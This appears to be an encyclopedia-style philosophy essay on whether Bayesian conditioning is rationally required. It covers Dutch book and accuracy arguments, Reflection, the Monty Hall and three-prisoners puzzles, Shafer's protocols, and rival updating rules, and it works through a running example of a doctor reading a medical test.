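The opponent has to know in advance whether the doctor will move above or below 0.0748, because that determines which side of each bet he takes. If she has no plan, he can't be sure of winning. Lewis heard this objection from a student, D. Kaplan, and from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. He conceded it but replied that being unable to tell how a given experience would change one's beliefs is a different kind of irrationality.

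That reply is hard to accept when applied to human beings, for a reason Lewis himself gives. His advice is for an idealized person who has already thought of every hypothesis. Ordinary people sometimes discover a hypothesis they had overlooked, and he agrees that they should then shift some of their belief to it, even though this is not conditioning. They can't plan that shift in detail before they make the discovery. So the betting argument applies to a doctor who has adopted a rule, but not to a doctor who has no rule and arrives at 0.05 in the afternoon.

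Howson objects to the argument even where there is a rule. A person who believes something today and its opposite tomorrow has not contradicted herself, because she never holds both beliefs at the same time. He credits the philosopher David Christensen with applying this point to betting prices. If the doctor thinks £74.77 is fair in the morning and £50 is fair in the afternoon, a bettor who deals with her at both times can profit, even though she has only changed her mind.

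Howson supports this with a case in which conditioning would be wrong. Suppose you are certain of some proposition A, but fear that a brain lesion will make you doubt it by tomorrow. Let B be the proposition that your credence in A tomorrow will be 0.5. Since you are certain of A now, your credence in A given B is 1. But if B is true, your credence in A tomorrow will be 0.5, so you cannot respond to B by conditioning on it. An opponent could sell you a bet on A at full price, called off if B is false, and buy it back tomorrow at half price, yet your present state of mind seems reasonable.

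A similar scheme of bets supports van Fraassen's principle of *Reflection*. Under this principle, your credence in A, supposing that your future credence in A will be r, should also be r. Bacchus and colleagues reject the principle, using examples from W. J. Talbott. A woman who intends to get drunk at a party is sure that afterwards she will be unfit to drive but will think she is fit. By Reflection, she should conclude now that she will be fit to drive. In another example, a man is almost certain that he is eating spaghetti today. In a year he will have forgotten, and his credence that he ate spaghetti today will be 0.1, because he eats it one day in ten. He should not lower his credence today to match.

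Philosophers disagree about whether one can accept the betting argument for conditioning but reject the one for Reflection. Rachael Briggs proposed a test meant to separate the two, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that it rules out some reasonable cases of self-doubt. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the betting argument for Reflection fallacious, but thinks that under suitable conditions it is still irrational to make a change of credence that violates Reflection. He treats conditioning as a special case, binding under those conditions but not universally.

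The examples suggest a simpler distinction, between planning a change in credence and predicting one. The woman at the party predicts her later confidence without endorsing it. If the doctor plans to move to 0.05 because she thinks that is the right response to a positive result, she has an opinion this morning about what a bet on illness would be worth after that result. That opinion conflicts with the price she gives this morning for the called-off bet.

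Howson would accept this but call the argument trivial. He says that if the doctor must already regard her planned credence as fair on the supposition of a positive result, it equals her conditional credence by definition. De Finetti's argument then connects that credence to the ratio. Howson is right that Lewis's bets add little to de Finetti's for someone who sees that the planned and conditional credences are answers to the same question. But a person can easily overlook this, as anyone who adopted Carnap's √s might, and she can see the conflict from the bets.

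### Refusing the bets

Bacchus and colleagues also object, more generally, that anyone who dislikes losing money can refuse a set of bets that guarantees a loss. She needs only deductive logic to recognize such a set, whatever her credences are. The doctor could decline the called-off bet in the morning, knowing that she will later want to sell it for less.

To rule this out, the argument has to imagine that someone forces her to name prices and accept every bet at those prices. Bacchus and colleagues see no reason why prices named under compulsion should express her beliefs. Even a calm and calculating bettor would not freely bet at prices equal to her credences, because a bet ties up her money until it is settled. She would want a return on that money, so the prices she would pay for a bet on illness and a bet on health would add up to less than the prize.

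Lewis's reply about the value of a transaction deals with the doctor's refusal to bet, because she still has two opinions about what the called-off bet is worth even if she never buys it. But his reply assumes that she has an exact opinion about its worth and that this opinion expresses her confidence. Someone who rejects the link between credences and prices will want an argument in which the doctor risks only being wrong, not losing money.

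### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, ask which plan for changing credences a person can expect to bring her closest to the truth. Like Lewis, they assume that the possible evidence forms a partition, so she will learn exactly one proposition from a list. They also need a way to score accuracy.

A common score is the squared error. If the doctor's credence in illness is x, her penalty is (1 − x)² if the patient is ill and x² if the patient is healthy. Suppose she plans to adopt x after a positive result. The positive cells of her table contribute

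0.008 × (1 − x)² + 0.099 × x²

to the penalty she expects in the morning. Some values are:

| Planned credence after a positive result | Expected penalty from the positive cells |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00785 |
| 0.05 | 0.00747 |
| 0.0748 | 0.00740 |
| 0.9 | 0.08027 |

The expected penalty is lowest at x = 8/107, and any other x raises it by 0.107 × (x − 8/107)². The same calculation for a negative result puts the minimum at 2/893, which is also the value conditioning gives.

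The general result requires a *strictly proper* score, but not squaring in particular. Under such a score, any credences that obey the axioms have a lower expected penalty than any alternative, when the expectation is calculated from those credences themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* begins from this property. In the doctor's case, strict propriety means that credences of 8/107 in illness and 99/107 in health minimize the expected penalty calculated with those same numbers as weights. Multiplying both weights by 0.107 gives 0.008 and 0.099, the doctor's morning credences in the positive cells, and does not change which plan has the lowest expected penalty.

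The old ratio of 8 to 99 enters the argument through the multiplication, because the doctor judges her plans using her morning credences, which have that ratio. Using them is easier to defend than simply demanding that she keep the ratio in the afternoon, because in the morning she has no other credences to use. But the argument still depends on her trusting them. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, ask why she should judge her plans by her prior. They add that some decision theorists reject maximizing expected value altogether, because it leaves too little room for risk aversion.

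The choice of score matters too. Suppose the doctor's penalty were the size of her error rather than its square. The expected penalty from the positive cells would then be 0.008 × (1 − x) + 0.099 × x, which is lowest when x is 0, so she would plan to respond to a positive test by becoming certain that the patient is healthy. The usual reply is that this score is bad for any purpose, because even before the test, a doctor with a credence of 0.01 in illness would expect a lower penalty if she dropped it to 0.

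In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that all proofs that beliefs must be probabilities are circular. His main examples are arguments from accuracy. A deductive proof needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so he thinks we would do better to assume from the start that beliefs are probabilities. He also thinks that any attempt to justify the premises will only lead to further assumptions that need justifying.

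Stated so generally, the charge would count against every valid proof, including those in geometry. A proof can still be useful if people find its premises more convincing than its conclusion. The charge has more force against particular premises. Strict propriety ensures that credences that obey the axioms never give someone a reason to abandon them without evidence. It protects only those credences, so someone who doubts the axioms may well feel that the score presupposes them. But the doctor already accepts the axioms for her credences at any one time, and asks only how she should plan to change them. Strict propriety is not a condition on learning, so the argument gives her a reason to plan to condition that she did not already have.

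### Accuracy whatever happens

Pettigrew and Briggs do not privilege the prior in their own argument. They score the morning credences and the plan together, and look for another pair that would be more accurate in every possible case. Their theorem assumes a partition and a strictly proper score. It also assumes that the score treats propositions separately and varies smoothly, and that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the earlier and later credences.

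Suppose the doctor plans to raise her credence in illness to 0.9 after a positive result. For simplicity, score just three of her credences by squared error: her morning credence in a positive result (0.107), her morning credence in "ill and positive" (0.008), and her credence in illness after a positive result (0.9), which counts only if the result is positive. If the result is positive and the patient is ill, her penalty is 0.893² + 0.992² + 0.1², or 1.792. The table compares her with a colleague whose three credences are 0.08, 0.064 and 0.8.

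| | Ill and positive | Healthy and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who plans to move to 0.9 | 1.792 | 1.608 | 0.0115 |
| Colleague who plans to move to 0.8 | 1.762 | 1.490 | 0.0105 |

The colleague does better in every column. He also plans to condition, since 0.064/0.08 is 0.8. The theorem guarantees that any combination that violates the rule of conditioning has a rival like his, which obeys both the axioms and the rule and is more accurate in every case.

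The colleague's plan is close to the doctor's, but his morning credences are very different. The theorem therefore shows that her morning credences and her plan don't fit together, but not that she should keep the credences and lower the 0.9. Similarly, a sure loss shows that a set of prices is incoherent without showing which price to correct. Greaves and Wallace's argument is more specific, since they take the prior as given and show which plan suits it.

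Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in another part of the theorem, which stated that if a coherent combination follows the rule, no rival can be at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. In his counterexample, a person gives the first of three possibilities a credence of 0 and the others 1/2 each. She will learn whether the first is true, and if it is, she plans to become certain of the second. Her plan counts as conditioning because the rule doesn't constrain responses to evidence that had a credence of zero. But a plan to become certain of the first would be more accurate if the first is true, and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen proved corrected versions of the theorem. The part that counts against the doctor's plan still holds, and he gave a simpler proof of it.

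### Choices before and after the evidence

Accuracy is not the only thing a doctor cares about. Pettigrew and Briggs describe a result published in 1976 by Peter Brown, who evaluated plans by the decisions they lead to. Suppose treatment does 15 units of good to an ill patient and 1 unit of harm to a healthy one. It is worth giving if the credence in illness is above 1/16, or 0.0625. A doctor who conditions will treat a patient who tests positive, and one who moves to 0.05 won't. By her morning credences, the expected benefit of treating after a positive result is

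0.008 × 15 − 0.099 × 1 = 0.021

so she expects to do worse by planning to move to 0.05. Brown proved that no plan has a higher expected value than conditioning, whatever the options. For every other plan, some set of options makes it strictly worse.

The same example illustrates *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that a person's choices after learning something agree with those she would have planned beforehand. In the morning the doctor prefers "treat if positive" to "never treat". If her credence has moved to 0.05 by the afternoon, she prefers not to treat. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, cite a 2002 result by the economist Ghirardato that, for preferences that fit the standard theory of expected utility, conditioning is the only dynamically consistent way to change credences. The argument doesn't involve an opponent or an accuracy score, but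 someone who thinks that a person may simply change her mind will reject the requirement.

### The average of the possible posteriors

Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, put forward what they believe is a new argument. A person who has given probabilities to some hypotheses, and to the data under each hypothesis, learns nothing new by merely thinking about the data she might get. So thinking about them should not change her probabilities. Metodiev and colleagues express this as a condition on averages. The possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes that lead to them, should average out to the prior. For a doctor who conditions,

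0.107 × 0.0748 + 0.893 × 0.0022 = 0.01

In one of their examples, an experiment has succeeded five times in a row. One hypothesis is that the chance of success is 1/2. The other leaves the chance open, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable at the start. The two hypotheses began with equal probabilities, and the open one now has a probability of 0.84. Another success would raise this to 0.90, and a failure would lower it to 0.60. Success has a probability of 0.80, so the average of the two possible new values, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current 0.84.

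Conditioning always satisfies this condition, but so do other rules. If the doctor plans to adopt x after a positive result and y after a negative one, the condition for her credence in illness is only that

0.107x + 0.893y = 0.01

She can satisfy it by never changing her mind, so that x and y are both 0.01. She can also plan to raise her credence to 0.05 after a positive result, if she plans to lower it to 0.0052 after a negative one. She can even respond backwards, lowering her credence to 0 after a positive result and raising it to 0.0112 after a negative one.

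*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* derives a unique rule from a stronger requirement. The average posterior must be correct after every event, and Metodiev and colleagues use Bayes' rule to specify the correct value for each event. But a positive result is one of these events. After it, there is only one posterior to average, so the requirement is just that this posterior equal the value Bayes' rule gives.

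Metodiev and colleagues acknowledge that they assume Bayes' rule but deny that this makes their argument circular. They say they have shown that if people update by Bayes' rule, no other set of beliefs satisfies the principle. But they also point out that their theorem covers other updating rules. Suppose we specify that the right credence in illness after any event is 0.01. The theorem then shows that never changing one's mind is the only rule that fits, so it gives no reason to prefer conditioning.

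One can rescue the idea by applying the condition on averages to more propositions, and adding that the doctor becomes certain of the result she sees. Take "ill and positive", which has a credence of 0.008 in the morning. After a negative result, her credence in it will be 0. After a positive result, it will equal her credence in illness, x. The average must equal the morning credence, so

0.107x + 0.893 × 0 = 0.008

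and x is 8/107. This argument doesn't assume the rule of conditioning. But its main premise, that nobody should expect her credence in any proposition to rise or fall on average, is closely related to Reflection. The woman on her way to the party expects her credence that she is unfit to drive to fall, and is right to expect it. The premise is plausible only for changes that a person endorses.

### From the plan to the act

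Suppose the doctor plans in the morning to set her credence to 0.075 if the test is positive. The test is positive, but she sets it to 0.05 instead. The arguments about plans don't show anything wrong with her plan, and they could apply to what she did only with a further premise.

Pettigrew and Briggs consider the principle, which they call controversial, that one should carry out a plan unless something happens that one failed to allow for. The doctor allowed for a positive result, so by this principle she should do as she planned. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, instead have her keep using her morning credences in the afternoon. They require a person who has learned something to minimize her expected inaccuracy by her old credences, counting only the possibilities that remain. With squared error, this gives 8/107. But by the afternoon the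 doctor's old credences are out of date, since they leave open whether the test is positive, and Pettigrew and Briggs doubt that she must still defer to them. If she uses her new credences instead, strict propriety implies that they have the lowest expected penalty, as a credence of 0.05 does when one calculates with 0.05.

Pettigrew and Briggs compare the doctor, who buys a bet for £74.77 and sells it for £50, to someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning and sells them that afternoon for slightly less. He would have had more money if he had never bought them, but selling them isn't irrational, because he has changed his mind. Pettigrew and Briggs conclude that credences before and after the evidence ought to fit together, but that having certain credences in the morning does not oblige a person to adopt the matching ones later. They admit that a sceptic could reject even this weaker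 conclusion by insisting that only accuracy at each moment matters.

Besides the argument from bets, Teller supported conditioning with a principle about equal credences. If a person is equally confident of two propositions that both imply E, learning E and nothing more should leave her equally confident of them. In his example, someone who thinks two runners equally likely to win a race, and learns only that one of them has won, should not start to favour either.

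Bacchus and colleagues add some details to the race. The runners are equally fit, and the observer is almost sure that they will tie. She knows that one of them needs to win to save his dying daughter, but she thinks that motivation makes little difference. Then she learns that somebody won. She reasons that she must have underestimated motivation, and now favours the desperate runner. Her only new evidence is that there was a winner, but it has led her to reassess the evidence she already had.

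Her reasoning is sensible, but she could have done it beforehand. Had she asked who would win if there were no tie, she might have noticed that a winner would be a sign that motivation matters, and given the desperate runner a higher credence from the start. Howson makes the general point that, apart from evidence about one's own future beliefs, the only reason not to condition on E is that learning it changes one's mind about how probable H is given E. Most of us sometimes need the evidence to prompt this thought, but an ideal reasoner would have worked it out already, so she would always condition.

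This concession could make the rule empty. Bacchus and colleagues observe that one can present any change of credence as conditioning from a revised prior. A doctor who moves to 0.05 could say that her prior of 0.01 was too high and should have been 1/153, or about 0.0065. With likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1, conditioning gives exactly 0.05. But if she had no special reason to lower the prior for this patient, she should also use 0.0065 for the next similar patient before any test. If she goes back to 0.01, she has not really revised her prior.

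Bacchus and colleagues object to deciding once and for all, in advance, how much any piece of evidence will count, but they accept conditioning in some cases. They agree that even frequentists would condition when they know the joint distribution of two quantities and learn the value of one. If the doctor's table records known frequencies for patients like hers, it is such a distribution, and the test gives her the value of one quantity. Bacchus and colleagues add that how to connect the frequencies to her beliefs is "a tricky question".

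## How the evidence was obtained

The doctor knows before the test that the result will be positive or negative and that she will see it. Evidence often arrives in a less orderly way, for example from somebody who chooses what to reveal. A person can then condition on true evidence and end up with the wrong credence.

The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. A player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant advised switching in 1990, she received thousands of letters, and many people, including professional mathematicians, insisted she was wrong.

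The usual assumptions are that the car is equally likely to be behind each door, and that the host always opens a door the player did not pick, reveals a goat and offers the switch. When the player's first pick is right, both of the other doors hide goats and the host has a choice. Let q be the probability that he then opens door 3.

### Two things the player has learned

Most people reason that there were three equally possible cases, that one has gone, and that the car is therefore equally likely to be behind either remaining door. The ratio formula gives the same answer if one applies it to "the car is not behind door 3":

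P(door 2 | not door 3) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

The player has learned that the car is not behind door 3, but she has also learned that the host opened door 3. The second proposition is more specific, because the car could be behind door 1 and the host could have opened door 2. To condition on it, she needs a list of possibilities that includes what the host does:

| Car | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
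|---|---|---|
| Behind door 1 | (1 − q)/3 | q/3 |
| Behind door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Behind door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to (1 + q)/3, so

P(door 2 | host opens door 3) = (1/3) / ((1 + q)/3) = 1/(1 + q)

*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) derives this formula and the matching one, 1/(2 − q), for a host who opens door 2. In its "Monty Crawl" version, the host is so tired that he always opens the nearest door he can, which makes q zero.

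| q | Switching wins, if he opens door 3 | Switching wins, if he opens door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After door 3 opens, the popular answer of 1/2 is right only if q is 1. Switching gives the player at least an even chance whatever q is, so she can decide to switch without knowing q, but she needs to know q to judge how confident to be.

Many explanations of the answer 2/3 leave q out. In a common one, the player's first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, and since she already knew the host would show her a goat, she has learned nothing about her own door. Fallis and Lewis (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, find this and similar shortcuts in more than twenty works, including one by Rosenthal, who had earlier called such reasoning "shaky". This reasoning is flawed because the player did not know which door the host would open. If q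 is 1, opening door 3 raises the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, and opening door 2 lowers it to zero.

A player who always switches wins two games in three on average, whatever q is. *The Three Doors Problem...-s* (2010) distinguishes this overall chance from the chance of winning given which door the host opened. If the host treats doors 2 and 3 alike, the chance of winning by switching is the same whichever one he opens. Since the average is 2/3, the chance is 2/3 in each case.

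*The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010) gives two ways to arrive at a q of 1/2. Someone may tell us that the host chooses at random, or we may know nothing about how he chooses. In the second case, the 1/2 is a credence about the host. A frequentist like von Mises could not use it, because he would have no record of the host's choices.

### Tallying the games

Suppose the player picks door 1 in 600 games, and the host has no preference between the other doors. The car is behind door 1 in about 200 games, and the host opens door 2 in 100 of these and door 3 in the other 100. He has to open door 3 in the 200 games with the car behind door 2, and door 2 in the 200 games with the car behind door 3.

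He therefore opens door 3 in 300 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 200 of them, or 2/3. The answer 1/2 comes from counting all 400 games in which the car is not behind door 3, since it is behind door 2 in 200 of these. The arithmetic is correct, but the host opened door 2 in 100 of the 400 games, and a player looking at an open door 3 knows that she is not in one of those.

A player who thinks the two doors equally good would refuse to pay even a small fee to switch, and over the 300 games she would win 100 cars instead of 200. Rosenthal reports that vos Savant asked mathematics classes to play the game with pennies and paper cups, and that they were astonished to find that vos Savant was right.

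Counting fails in the same way with an ordinary die. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a die and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If it is 3 or 4, both statements are true, and he picks one at random with equal probability. If you hear the first statement, the probability that he rolled a 3 or 4 is 1/3, because he always makes that statement after a 1 or 2 but only half the time after a 3 or 4. Counting the four remaining faces would give 1/2.

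Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, call the short list of possibilities, such as three doors or six faces, the naive space. Their sophisticated space also includes what a person might observe or hear in each case. They point out that the difficulty is the same whether the probabilities are frequencies from weeks of watching the show or a contestant's own credences.

These examples don't contradict the product rule. Before the host moves, a bet on door 2 that is called off if the car is behind door 3 has a fair price of 1/2. If q is 1/2, a bet on door 2 that is called off if the host opens door 2 has a fair price of 2/3. A player can coherently accept both prices.

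The examples don't count against the rule of conditioning either, because the rule applies to someone who learns E "and nothing more", and the player has learned more than that the car is not behind door 3. Even Mellor's pro rata rule gives the right answer in the larger table. Crossing out the column where the host opens door 2 leaves q/3 and 1/3, and scaling them up in proportion gives a probability of 1/(1 + q) that the car is behind door 2. Fallis and Lewis likewise accept the method of crossing out possibilities, if the initial list is rich enough.

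### Shafer's demand for a protocol

In 1985 Shafer argued that conditioning on B is legitimate only if a protocol fixed in advance included B among the things one might learn. *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2021) retells one of his examples. A pack contains only the aces and twos of hearts and spades. A dealer gives a colleague two of the four cards, so the probability that she has both aces is 1/6. If he asks whether she has an ace and she says yes, the probability rises to 1/5. If he asks instead whether she has the ace of hearts and she says yes, it rises to 1/3.

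Now suppose the dealer asks whether she has an ace, and she replies, "Yes, in fact I have the ace of hearts." Her reply alone does not justify answering 1/3 again. If it did, naming the ace of spades would also justify 1/3. Anyone with an ace can name one or the other, so the dealer could go from 1/5 to 1/3 before she named either.

The dealer had planned for a yes or a no, but she volunteered a remark, so the answer depends on what she would say if she had both aces. Let r be the probability that she would then name hearts. Two other hands contain the ace of hearts and no other ace, so the probability of two aces is r/(r + 2). This is 1/3 if she would always name hearts and zero if she would always name spades. If she would choose at random, it is 1/5, which a commenter also reached for a similar puzzle under the LessWrong post *Drawing Two Aces*.

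Shafer pictures a protocol as a tree. If someone makes n observations in a fixed order, each with two possible results, there are 2^n possible sequences of results. Any set of sequences is an event, so there are 2^(2^n) events, but the tree branches at only 2^n − 1 nodes. Three observations give 256 events and 7 branching nodes, plus 8 nodes at the ends of the branches. Five observations give over four billion events and 31 branching nodes.

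Only a node can represent what the person has learned at some stage. For instance, "exactly two of the three results were positive" is an event with a probability, but someone who sees the results one by one never learns only that. Shafer concludes that it is an illusion to think one has a method for updating on every event. In his view, de Moivre's betting argument and its later variants, including the sure-loss argument for conditioning, support conditioning only on what the protocol allows one to learn.

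### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians commonly answer that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. The player gets the right answer by conditioning on the host's opening door 3, and the dealer by conditioning on his colleague's remark.

Shafer replies that this advice already requires a protocol. To condition on the fact that she learned something, a person needs a set of possibilities that specifies what she will and won't learn at every point. He calls it "deceptive" to leave this requirement unstated, because stating it would let people see that they often cannot meet it.

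Shafer had illustrated the problem earlier, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), with a puzzle that has the same structure as Monty Hall. A prisoner, Art, knows that the authorities will execute one of three men, Art, Bob or Carl, and release the other two. He persuades a guard to name a man other than Art who will be released, and the guard names Carl. If Art conditions on "Carl will be released", his credence in his own execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and it would have risen just as much had the guard named Bob. If he conditions on what the guard said, and thinks the guard would choose at random when free to name either man, it stays at 1/3. Shafer says that if Art has no idea how the guard would choose, he has no way to make a good Bayesian argument.

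Some Bayesians would tell Art to use 1/2 because he has no reason to expect one name more than the other. He can hold that credence, but it comes from the principle of insufficient reason, not from the rule of conditioning. Someone who distrusts that principle can still work out a range. If the guard's chance of naming Carl could be anything from 0 to 1, Art's credence in his own execution could be anything from 0 to 1/2. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Gong and Meng also treat such paradoxes as stories that fix only some of the probabilities and leave the others imprecise.

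Shafer's demand for a model of the entire learning process seems too strong for a person who has already heard the news. The player needs to know only how likely the host was to open door 3 for each place the car might be. What else he might have done matters only if it affects those probabilities. Even these probabilities can be hard to supply. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a lost soldier who hears by radio that if she is in enemy territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one part of it rather than another. She could hardly have listed beforehand all the messages that headquarters might send, or said when it would send each one.

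In 1992 Shafer took a milder position than his strict thesis, allowing that a Bayesian argument without a protocol can be persuasive if nothing systematically biases the choice of information. The guard's information does not meet this condition, because it always leaves Art among those who might die. Shafer wanted to state the condition more exactly, but saw no obvious way to do so without describing how the information was chosen, which would bring the protocol back.

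### When simple conditioning is safe

Suppose someone receives a true report that the actual possibility is in some set U. She can condition on U in the naive space exactly when the probability of receiving that report is the same for every possibility in U. The report then leaves the relative probabilities of those possibilities unchanged. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*.

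When the host opens door 3, the set is {door 1, door 2}. He opens door 3 with probability q if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2, so the condition holds only if q is 1. When he opens door 2, the set is {door 1, door 3}. He opens door 2 with probability 1 − q if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 3, so the condition holds only if q is 0. Since q can't be both 1 and 0, no host who follows the rules can satisfy the condition for both doors.

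Small changes to the game make simple conditioning correct. In Rosenthal's "Monty Fall" version, the host slips on a banana peel and pushes open a door that happens to hide a goat. If he was equally likely to fall against door 2 or door 3, he would reveal a goat behind door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. The car is therefore equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2. The answer is the same if the player asks whether the car is behind door 3 and the host truthfully says no. In all these versions, she learns that the car is not behind door 3.

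Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if no two possible reports overlap. The doctor's test meets this requirement, since no result is both positive and negative. But suppose she relies on a laboratory that phones only when a result is positive, and that it fails to report a random half of the positive results. Among patients who test positive, a call is equally probable for the ill and the healthy, so her credence in illness after a call should still be 0.075. Silence is compatible with every cell of her table but is more probable after a negative result, so it should lower her credence from 0.01 to about 0.006.

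Overlap also explains a puzzle about families that Neufeld and Finnestad discuss. Among families with two children, at least one of them a boy, the probability of two boys is 1/3. Given at least one boy born on a Tuesday, it is 13/27. The puzzle is that this figure is the same for every day of the week, yet hearing a boy's day of birth need not raise the probability. This is possible because a family with two boys can fit two of these descriptions. The probability stays at 1/3 if the parent mentions a boy's day of birth, choosing the boy at random if there are two. It is 13/27 if somebody asks whether the family has a boy born on a Tuesday and the parent says yes.

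In medical research, the condition often concerns missing data. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial in which some patients drop out before the final measurement. If patients are equally likely to drop out whatever the drug's effect on them, researchers can estimate its effect in the whole group from those who stayed. In one actual study, physicians judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different. The recorded data cannot show whether the condition holds, because any pattern of reports could have come from probabilities that satisfy it. Researchers need to know or assume something about why patients leave.

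### Which possibilities to list

Neither the ratio formula nor counting determines how detailed the list of possibilities should be. Even "the host opened door 3" is a summary of what the player saw. Fallis and Lewis remark that if the host tosses a coin to choose between two goats, he has to hide the toss from the player. If she saw it, she would know that he had a choice, and therefore that the car is behind door 1. The answer 2/3 would then be wrong for her, although switching still wins 2/3 of the games in which he opens door 3.

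One can leave out a detail if it is equally probable in every remaining possibility, given everything else one has learned. The colour of the host's tie probably meets this condition, but his hesitation before opening the door may not. Deciding which details matter requires either a judgment about likelihoods or records of many games that include details such as the hesitation.

This removes an advantage that counting seemed to have over credences. The sceptic's first premise was that the product rule is plain arithmetic when probabilities are shares of cases. But 200/400 and 200/300 are both correct shares, and the player cannot choose between them by arithmetic alone. The Bayesian has the same difficulty, since both called-off bets have coherent prices.

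But it doesn't follow that the player may respond to the open door however she likes. Suppose she accepts the larger table but plans to give door 1 a credence of 1/2 whichever door the host opens. An opponent can buy a bet on door 1 from her now for a third of the prize and sell it back for half after the host opens a door, so she is certain to lose a sixth of the prize. The sure-loss argument therefore supports conditioning on which door the host opens, and counts against conditioning only on the car's not being behind that door.

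## Whether other updating rules are equally arbitrary

The sceptic concluded that, where there are no cases to count, nothing favours conditioning over any other way of changing credences. The alternatives so far have mostly been single numbers, such as the 0.05 or 0.9 that the doctor might adopt after a positive result. People have also proposed general rules that differ from conditioning, usually for a specific purpose. If these rules and conditioning are all equally arbitrary, none of them should have a fault that conditioning lacks.

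### Five rivals and one test

Before the test, the doctor's credences are 0.008 in "ill and positive", 0.002 in "ill and negative", 0.099 in "healthy and positive" and 0.891 in "healthy and negative". A positive result rules out the two negative cells, which together hold 0.893. Conditioning scales up the other two in proportion and gives the disease a credence of 0.075. Other rules give different results:

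- *Imaging*, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, moves the weight of each excluded possibility to the remaining one most like it. If a case is most like the one where the patient has the same state of health, the 0.002 joins the 0.008, and the credence in the disease is 0.01, as before.
- *Equal additions* split the 0.893 evenly between the two positive cells. This is the rule that came from minimizing squared distance, and it puts the credence in the disease at about 0.45.
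- The *power rule* raises each likelihood to some power before applying Bayes' theorem. With a power of 1/2, a positive result multiplies the odds on the disease by √8, or 2.83, instead of 8. The odds become 2.83 to 99, and the credence is 0.028.
- The *explanatory bonus* adds a fixed amount to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. The disease explains a positive result better than health does, since the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.1. With a bonus of 0.01, the credence is (0.008 + 0.01)/(0.107 + 0.01), or 0.15.
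- The *halfway rule* takes the average of the old credence and the one that conditioning recommends, which is 0.042.

| Rule | Disease, after a positive result | Disease, after a negative result | Average, weighted by 0.107 and 0.893 | Keeps the ratio of 8 to 99 | Same result in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| Imaging | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | No | Not always |
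| Equal additions | 0.45 | 0.056 | 0.098 | No | Yes |
| Power rule | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.007 | No | Yes |
| Explanatory bonus | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.018 | No | Not if applied one result at a time |
| Halfway rule | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Yes | No |

If the average differs from 0.010, the doctor can predict before the test whether her credence will tend to rise or fall. With equal additions, she would expect it to rise almost tenfold, and even a negative result would raise it.

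Under imaging, her average credence in the disease after the test equals her credence before it only because neither result changes that credence. Her credence in "ill and positive" starts at 0.008, but it would become 0.010 after a positive result and zero after a negative one, which averages 0.001 when weighted by the probability of each result.

### Imaging and altered records

If a colleague changes the patient's record to show a positive result whatever the test found, the probability that the patient is ill is still 0.01, because the change does not affect the patient's health. Imaging gives this answer because it keeps the patient's health fixed while the result varies. It suits suppositions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as if Oswald had not shot Kennedy.

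*Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) also lists imaging, alongside conditioning, as a way to update on fully trusted information. But imaging works badly for the doctor, because if her credence will be 0.01 whatever the result, she has no reason to run the test. A different idea of which cases are most alike would give a different number, but imaging doesn't determine which idea to use.

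Imaging can also undo earlier learning. Suppose a detective thinks three people equally likely to have stolen a painting: the twins Tom and Tim, and an unrelated woman, Ann. She learns that Tom is innocent and moves his third of her credence to Tim, who is most like him. Then she learns that Tim is innocent too. Tom is most like Tim, so two-thirds of her credence moves to Tom, whom she has already cleared. Had she cleared them in the opposite order, it would have ended up on Tim. She can prevent this by permanently excluding cleared suspects, but imaging does not require that.

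### When the evidence is uncertain

The doctor may read the test strip in poor light, so that her credence in a positive result rises from 0.107 to 0.7 but not to 1. The rule of conditioning does not cover this case. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that she keep her conditional credences and weight them by her new credences in the two results:

P_new(H) = 0.7 × P_old(H|E) + 0.3 × P_old(H|not-E)

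Jeffrey's rule gives 0.053. It keeps the ratio of 8 to 99 between the positive cells and the ratio of 2 to 891 between the negative ones. If the total probability of the positive cells is 1 instead of 0.7, the rule reduces to conditioning, so it extends conditioning rather than competing with it. The rule does not determine whether 0.7 is the right probability to start from.

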